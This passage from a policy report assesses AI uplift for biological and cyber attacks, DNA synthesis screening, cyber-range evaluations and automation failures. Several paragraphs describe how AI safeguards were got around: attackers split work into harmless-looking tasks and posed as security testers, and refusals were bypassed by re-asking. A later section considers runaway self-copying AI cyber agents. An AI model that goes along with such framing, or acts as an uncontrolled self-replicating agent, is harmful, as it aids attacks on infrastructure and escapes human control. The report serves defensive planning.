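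The AI group did better on most of the more detailed measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat reducing people's chances of success and with AI more than doubling them. The researchers also chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned comparison, which is a reason to give the estimate less weight.

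*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a much larger effect for work done entirely on computers. Ten people without science backgrounds answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer exercises and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

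AI raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a big improvement of nearly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times overstates this gain, because its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores.

AI made no clear difference on one exercise, in which everyone received the scientific paper the task was based on. The researchers suspect this was because participants only had to read the paper, not search for the right literature. If they are right, much of AI's value to novices lies in finding and combining published research. On most of the tests, the AI models alone did better than the novices using them.

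Both results can be right, because a novice taking a computer-based test only has to give the correct answer, while in a laboratory someone must also carry out each step by hand and notice when it goes wrong. A tool that greatly improves the answers may therefore barely change how many people finish the laboratory work. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap, since both studies used much the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Scores also fall on computer-based tests when the tasks are more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tests with such tasks, reports accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier version. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) also concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

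Both studies are now out of date for planners' purposes, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, while virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for later models. The laboratory trial shows what novices could do with mid-2025 AI. A government that wants to know what they can do now will have to pay for another trial, preferably with more participants.

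### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that chatbots are useful for research and planning, but argues that most of the remaining work is physical and depends on skill that comes from years of practice. She gives the example of a seven-step plan in which each step has a 50% chance of working. The plan would succeed less than 1% of the time, and help with a few steps would still leave its overall chance very low.

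Some of the trial's results support her. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to connect the steps into a single project.

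Olvera's arithmetic also counts against her argument. Seven steps at 50% each give an overall chance of about 0.8%. If AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to work, raising each to 70%, the overall chance would be about 8%, ten times as high. If AI helped with only two of the seven, it would be about 1.5%. A modest effect on each step could therefore matter a great deal if it applied to nearly all of them, but nobody has measured whether it does. The calculation also assumes one try at each step, while a patient attacker can repeat failed steps.

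The trial's chat records offer another reply to Olvera. Analysts at SecureBio and RAND read them and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. In the DNA assembly task, for example, the models often got the sequences and supplies wrong. Failures that followed bad advice don't tell us much about whether a lack of manual skill would have stopped the participants had the advice been good. The difference matters because better models can fix bad advice much more easily than they can fix a lack of manual skill.

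An attacker might also pay for the skill. Outside companies already do parts of legitimate laboratory work, and the experts who spoke to the New York Times worried that a chatbot could help coordinate the outsourced parts. The bottleneck also does not apply to trained biologists, who already know how to do the work and can recognise a wrong suggestion. They are the people most able to cause a catastrophe, but the novice studies provide almost no information about how much AI helps them.

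A lack of hands-on skill seems to have been one barrier for novices in mid-2025, but not the only one. Errors in the models' advice were another, and they are the barrier most likely to have shrunk since then. How much any improvement has raised the success rate is unknown.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening limits access to materials, so it can stop an attacker no matter which chatbot or textbook the plan came from. It usefully complements the safeguards on AI models, which do nothing about open-weight models.

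Nucleic acid screening is older than the concern about AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse. For most of the time since, screening has been voluntary for suppliers. Gammack, whose own company makes DNA, calls this largely an honour system, in which a company that skips the checks may win the order.

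AI makes sequence comparison a less reliable way to screen DNA orders. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used open-source design tools to rewrite proteins of concern so that their sequences changed but their predicted function did not. The screening software that suppliers use could not reliably detect the new versions. The team then helped develop patches, after which the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so it isn't known how many of the missed proteins would have been harmful. This case went well for defenders because friendly researchers found the weakness first and gave the software's makers time to respond.

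In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that screening only gene-length DNA orders is no longer enough because of advances in DNA assembly. Citing SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, they add that the abilities of AI agents may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They still strongly support screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

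On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). It replaces a 2024 framework that also tied screening to federal research funding but relied mostly on suppliers' own attestations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers.
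- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code. They also have to check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and store their records for a minimum of eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers.
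- Violators can lose their federal funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its main weakness is that it covers only people who take federal research money, which a terrorist group is unlikely to do. Such a group would face screening only if its supplier chose to screen every customer. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may well do so, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for it.

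*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by *Science*, reports other problems that specialists have raised. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a way around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that attackers can obtain a dangerous pathogen without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but isn't sure NIST will get the money to carry it out.

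Only Congress can cover everyone else. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in its next session. The usual resistance to regulation seems weak here. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

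A US screening law would not cover foreign suppliers that sell only abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Physical shipments are another gap because border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

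### Defences once an outbreak has begun

DNA screening can't help after an outbreak starts, and it does nothing about natural pandemics. Gronvall considers it necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccine research, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help whatever the origin of the disease, and so would be useful even if an attack never comes.

Disease surveillance lets health officials respond to outbreaks sooner. If cases double every four days, officials who detect an outbreak two weeks earlier face about one-eleventh as many cases when they begin to respond. Hospitals' reports of unusual illness, wastewater tests and genetic sequencing can all help detect an outbreak. A test that looks only for known pathogens may miss an engineered one, much as DNA screening can miss a redesigned protein. Sequencing that doesn't rely on a list of known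 pathogens is therefore especially valuable. AI may help to interpret the results. The startup Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

AI that speeds up only the design of vaccines would save little time against a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The first COVID-19 vaccines to complete large trials received authorisation about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was very fast by historical standards. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. AI could help more with a virus for which nobody knows what a good vaccine looks like. If physical work is the bottleneck for attackers, it will probably slow down defenders too. To benefit much from AI, a government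 needs factories and trial networks that are ready before an outbreak.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. The lab is supposed to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Protective equipment depends less than other defenses on which pathogen is spreading. A good respirator filters out airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry, and better ventilation and air filtration work in much the same way. These measures can protect nurses, power plant operators and food workers during the months before a vaccine exists. Respirators have to be in stock, fit properly and be worn, and they do much less against a disease that spreads through food or water. But an attacker who used AI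 to redesign a protein could evade screening lists or some vaccines more easily than a respirator.

The ability to trace an attack also matters, mainly because it can deter governments and organised groups that fear retaliation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could help design biological agents that existing methods cannot trace, but expects AI to help investigators keep up.

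US policy is moving in different directions. Besides the DNA screening rules, the White House issued a policy in July 2026 on high-risk life-science research. It makes researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on such work, and calls for monitoring the dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But the administration had cut some biodefence funding and left important federal posts empty, as SFist relayed in April. Unless it has since filled those posts and restored the money, the country may be becoming less able to handle an outbreak if a dangerous DNA order gets through, even as its screening of those orders improves.

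## Assessing large-scale cyberattack

A model's score on a computer-based test should be a better guide to what people can do with it in a cyberattack than in a biological attack, because a cyberattacker works almost entirely on computers. A biological attacker has to do much of the work by hand, which seems to be part of what held novices back. Cyber test scores are still imperfect, mainly because most of the test networks have had nobody defending them.

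Companies and governments already deal with frequent hacking. Planners need to know whether AI makes the rare attack that overwhelms these institutions more likely or larger.

### Costly or catastrophic?

An ordinary cyberattack hits one organisation, which loses money or data and then recovers. Four things can make an attack far worse, especially in combination:

- Widely shared software. One flaw in a product that thousands of organisations use exposes all of them at once.
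- Spread without human help. A program that copies itself from machine to machine can reach more victims without more attackers, and its makers may be unable to stop it.
- Effects on physical services. People can die when power, water or hospital care stops, which rarely happens when a company loses its customer records.
- Slow recovery. Most utilities and hospitals can get through a day without their computers. After several weeks, fuel and spare parts run short and the staff are exhausted.

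The best benchmark is NotPetya, a malicious program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. It entered Ukraine through an update to accounting software that many companies there used to file their taxes. It then copied itself across their networks, using a flaw in Windows and any passwords it found, and scrambled the disks of the machines it reached. Within hours it had spread to the networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

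NotPetya fully had the first two features and partly had the other two. It disrupted ports, hospitals and the production of medicines but caused no long blackout, and most of the big companies it hit were working again within weeks. For the United States, it was expensive but not a catastrophe. An attack of the same reach that also disabled the controls of power and water systems, or damaged equipment that takes months to replace, could well have been catastrophic.

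Russia aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine, but it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. An attacker could therefore cause a global catastrophe without intending to, so planners can't estimate the risk just by counting the groups that want to cause one.

### What attackers already do with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers got around the safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. The group got into only a few of its targets, and some of the logins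 in the model's output didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's account, the source of these details, contained no technical details they could check.

A year later, attackers had a free tool for the same kind of work, an open-source program called ARTEX that lets an AI model of the user's choice run an intrusion. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, energy companies, hospitals and government bodies, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI said that people with minimal technical expertise could run several intrusions at once. Most attackers paired ARTEX with cheap DeepSeek models, which had no obvious safeguards against requests presented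 as security testing. The developer took the code down in October, but copies still circulate.

The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If that is right, it is far more than the handful of successes in 2025. In another case, which involved shared software, attackers compromised customers of a ConnectWise backup service. The Vanguard USA reports that this gave access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts, but the FBI, quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning* (2026), refers to "attempted sign-ins", a much weaker claim.

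The known damage is still well short of NotPetya's. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attack in October disrupted the Commission's payroll, leave requests and other personnel services for more than ten days. The Commission had taken some of those services offline itself as a precaution. Britain's benefits department lost some of its online services for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. US officials also suspect Chinese hackers of using ARTEX against systems that the CIA and FBI use, but the extent of those breaches is unclear, according to Newsbomb's *Στο στόχαστρο CIA και FBI από Κινέζους χάκερς*, a Greek account of New York Times reporting.

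In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. That is mildly reassuring about spies and thieves, who usually want their victims' systems to keep running, but less so about groups that have wanted to do serious damage and lacked the skill.

### What frontier models can do in tests

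Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a small company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

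These ranges leave out many of the obstacles a real attacker would face. The models start with access to the network, face no defenders or defensive software, and are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

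AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or roughly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI warns that its estimates for the longest tasks depend on only six tasks, and that the newest models complete nearly all of these, so the test can no longer measure those models properly.

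*The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends and do not represent a sudden jump. It cites a forecast of software engineering scores that turned out to be about right. AISI's results are more relevant here because they measure hacking. Whether or not there has been a sudden jump, a defence plan based on last year's models is out of date.

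In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In trials led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

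This is another self-assessment. OpenAI had some reason to avoid the rating, which requires stronger safeguards before release, though calling a product dangerously capable can also be good advertising. Outside evidence is more mixed. The security firm Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). Astra also scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranges without defenders don't test evasion, so Astra may have improved least at one of the skills that matter most against a real security team.

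AISI has since tested models on a harder range, Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of its target in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

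Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also lists several things that made the range easier to attack than a real network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Most small utilities have no such team either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the result doesn't prove that a model could get past a capable team, but he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

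### How long before anyone can download it?

OpenAI can limit who uses Astra's cyber abilities, but nobody can do that with an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in June 2026. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again.

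If the lag stays the same, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not be able to repeat the recent jumps so quickly. Price is less of an obstacle. A full attempt at one of the ranges cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was noticeably weaker.

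### Could an AI attack spread by itself?

NotPetya could use only the methods of attack its developers had built into it. An AI agent that copied itself might find a different way into each new network. University of Toronto researchers published a study of AI-driven computer worms in June 2026.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that a catastrophe could plausibly come from an agent that a government builds for war and then loses control of. Governments would probably design such agents to attack power, water and fuel systems, because threatening these systems is useful for coercion. Some states might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy cuts them off. Unlike a runaway drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, a runaway software agent can keep copying itself.

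When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they considered independent decision-making during an operation the weakest of the capabilities it would need. The results on AISI's ranges suggest that AI is now much better at this.

The main obstacle to this scenario is computing power. NotPetya was a small program that could run on any office computer, while a capable AI model needs expensive hardware or a connection to the company that supplies it, which can close the account if it notices the misuse. Attackers can partly get around this by running an open-weight model on hijacked servers or paying with other people's accounts. The Vanguard USA cites an Amazon finding that one group stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys. People were presumably still running that operation, but an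 agent that could do the same would be much harder to shut down. An AI-driven NotPetya is plausible, but nobody has yet seen one outside research.

A group could also use AI only to write the worm. The finished program would be as small as NotPetya and spread without further help from a model. Planners should probably worry about this version first, because it avoids the hardware problem.

### The race between attack and repair

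When a software company fixes a flaw, it publishes an update, or patch. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. AI can speed up both the attack and the repair.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100,000 systems have a flaw and owners patch half of the still-vulnerable systems every 20 days. The number still vulnerable after *t* days is 100,000 × ½^(*t*/20). If attackers need 20 days to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), 50,000 systems will still be vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts this to one day, about 96,600 will be.

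The owners could respond by patching faster, so that half of the remaining unpatched systems are fixed every 5 days. The table shows the effect of this change, and what happens if 10,000 of the systems are too old to patch.

| Exploit ready on | Half patched every 20 days | Half patched every 5 days | Every 5 days, with 10,000 unpatchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 96,600 | 87,100 | 88,300 |
| Day 20 | 50,000 | 6,250 | 15,600 |
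| Day 120 | 1,600 | 0 | 10,000 |

Faster patching protects almost 44,000 extra systems against the slow attacker but fewer than 10,000 against the fast one. To get the day-one figure down to 50,000, owners would have to patch half their systems within a day. That is roughly the pace the NCSC now wants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws in hours rather than days.

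Patching a power plant quickly is risky because a patch can break the machine it is supposed to protect. Careful operators therefore test patches first and install them during planned maintenance. American and other Western officials have warned that rushed repairs could cause serious outages, Newsbomb reports.

The bottom row shows the value of a head start. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a flaw that attackers can't find until an open-weight model catches up four months later. By then, even at the slow rate of patching, only about 1,600 systems are still vulnerable. But defenders lose the head start if attackers get access to the closed model or work out the flaw from the patch. If attackers find the flaw first, all 100,000 systems are exposed and there is no patch to install.

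Even quick patching would not have stopped NotPetya entirely. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited more than three months before the attack, but the malware could steal an administrator's password from a single unpatched machine and use it to get into patched machines on the same network.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders have some advantages. They know their own systems, can read their own code, and don't have to avoid detection while they look for flaws. A software company can also protect all its customers with one repair. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform, and found a mistake in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

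Defenders also get the best models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the most critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work, and planned to add more defenders later. These programmes address the most dangerous flaws if they reach the makers of widely shared software.

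Sceptics add that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch, as Epoch AI notes. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster but otherwise proves little, because catastrophic attacks are rare and it would take years without one to show that the risk had stayed low.

Attackers may have an advantage because one overlooked flaw can be enough for them, and a criminal doesn't have to test an exploit as carefully as a hospital has to test a patch. Safeguards on closed models help, but they don't stop every attempt at misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI has other safeguards for requests the model doesn't refuse, including monitoring, but open-weight models have no such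 backup.

AISI found that models get further in its cyber ranges the more computing they use, with no sign of levelling off, so money matters as well. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Google or Microsoft can outspend nearly any criminal, but a town's water department can't, and its supplier may not be able to either.

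Old equipment adds to the risk of a large-scale cyberattack. Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, and some of their makers no longer publish patches or no longer exist. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them serving fewer than 3,300 people, and few of the small ones employ a security specialist. In 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, without needing AI. The device was connected to the internet, and that type of controller came with a default password of 1111.

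Whether AI favours attackers or defenders probably depends on how quickly each system's owner can fix flaws. In the long run, AI may well favour the defenders of browsers, phones and large cloud services, whose makers can find flaws early and send out patches automatically. But it favours the attackers of systems that nobody can patch quickly, many of which supply water, power or medical care. The average company could therefore become safer over the next few years while the risk of a catastrophic attack rises.

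### What planners can do

The first job is to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Governments can help decide which software gets attention first. It would make sense to favour products that many utilities and hospitals share, whose failure can stop a physical service, and that take a long time to repair. The big technology companies need little help finding and fixing flaws. The small firms that make pump controllers, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, need both access to good models and people to fix the flaws the models find. If a model finds 500 flaws in a month and the supplier has enough engineers to fix only 50, access to the model alone will leave most of them unfixed.

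Disconnecting equipment is the better option when nobody can patch it. Haigh advises taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them. Utilities can also separate their industrial controls from both the internet and their own office networks. The models in Zero Energy crossed between parts of a network that were separated by software controls. A one-way gateway is a stronger barrier because its hardware lets readings out of the plant but can't carry commands back in.

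Security advice tends to overlook the cost of separating control systems from the internet. Small utilities often connect their controls because one engineer looks after a dozen sites and can't drive to all of them. To disconnect, such a utility would have to hire more people, and somebody would have to pay for them. It would also have to remove contractors' maintenance links, another common gap, or the separation would achieve little.

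Planners should also assume that some attacks will succeed, and get utilities to rehearse running their systems by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on manually, and most customers had it back within six hours. Aliquippa's operators also switched to manual control. Dubber and Lazar call for this kind of analogue backup because it works even if nobody can remove the attacker from the network.

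Manual operation takes many more people than most plans allow for. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers. A hypothetical utility with 20 pumping stations would therefore need about 84 people to run them all by hand, but might employ only 15. The utility could discover this shortage in an afternoon's rehearsal. It could then decide which few stations must keep running, train retired staff and arrange to borrow workers from neighbouring utilities. Borrowing won't work if an attack on shared software has hit the neighbours too, so state planners need to know how many utilities are counting on the same people.

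Recovery needs the same kind of practice. Maersk was able to rebuild its network partly because a power cut had kept one important server in Ghana offline during the attack, preserving a clean copy of data that the company had lost everywhere else. A utility can get the same protection on purpose by keeping offline backups and regularly checking that it can rebuild from them. Spare parts matter more if an attack damages machinery, because a replacement for a large power transformer can take a year or more to arrive.

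## Assessing failures of infrastructure and markets that run on AI

Manual controls and offline backups protect a utility against hackers. They matter just as much when the AI that a utility, hospital or bank uses fails by accident.

How bad such a failure can get depends on what the AI controls. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which agencies from seven countries co-wrote, the AI near industrial machinery is typically a predictive model. It learns from sensor data to spot a failing part, balance loads or recommend a setting to an operator. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the business offices. That may be changing. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that infrastructure organisations are adopting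 generative AI and agents faster than they are developing ways to check them.

### Too much trust and too little practice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when they have good reason to doubt it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology* by giving 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiment measures how well people catch wrong answers, not how often real systems give them.

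On this evidence, a human reviewer may be a weak safeguard, though planners often count on one. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 80% of these lets one through every 5,000 decisions on average, while a reviewer who catches 20% lets one through every 1,250.

People who rely on a machine also get less practice at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. A drop that large is worrying, although the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

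In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. More reliable automation can leave operators even less prepared for such emergencies, because they get less practice and have to take over only when conditions are already bad.

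### Faults that outrun people

The US air traffic network turned out to be tightly coupled. On 13 November 2026, a technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the Federal Aviation Administration's network, when about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the network. Older equipment became unstable, and the trouble reached 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic control centres. The government halted departures nationwide, and traffic resumed almost five hours after the trouble began. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the halt didn't directly cause all of them.

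The companies still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to that month's outages (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*), but neither company has blamed AI for this one. The case shows how far a failure at one small installation can spread. Air traffic could at least stop safely, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed without harm (Travel Noire, *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*), whereas a power grid or an intensive care ward can't simply stop and wait for repairs.

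Markets are coupled even more tightly. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold even faster. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's order contributed to the crash, but the episode shows that programs can together cause a crash even when each does what its designers intended. These programs followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI.

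### Conditions nobody tested

On 12 November 2026, the day before the ground stop, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a software defect that took effect only when planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and the North American peak coincided. The system would normally have handled that combination. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. As servers failed, the system sent their work to the others, and in less than two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft says AI tools didn't cause this outage either.

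AI models have an extra weakness because they learn from past data. CISA and its partner agencies warn of "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. A model can also be inaccurate from its first day in a new place. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a big supplier of hospital software. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the study's methods and later revised the model.

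### Ten utilities and one faulty model

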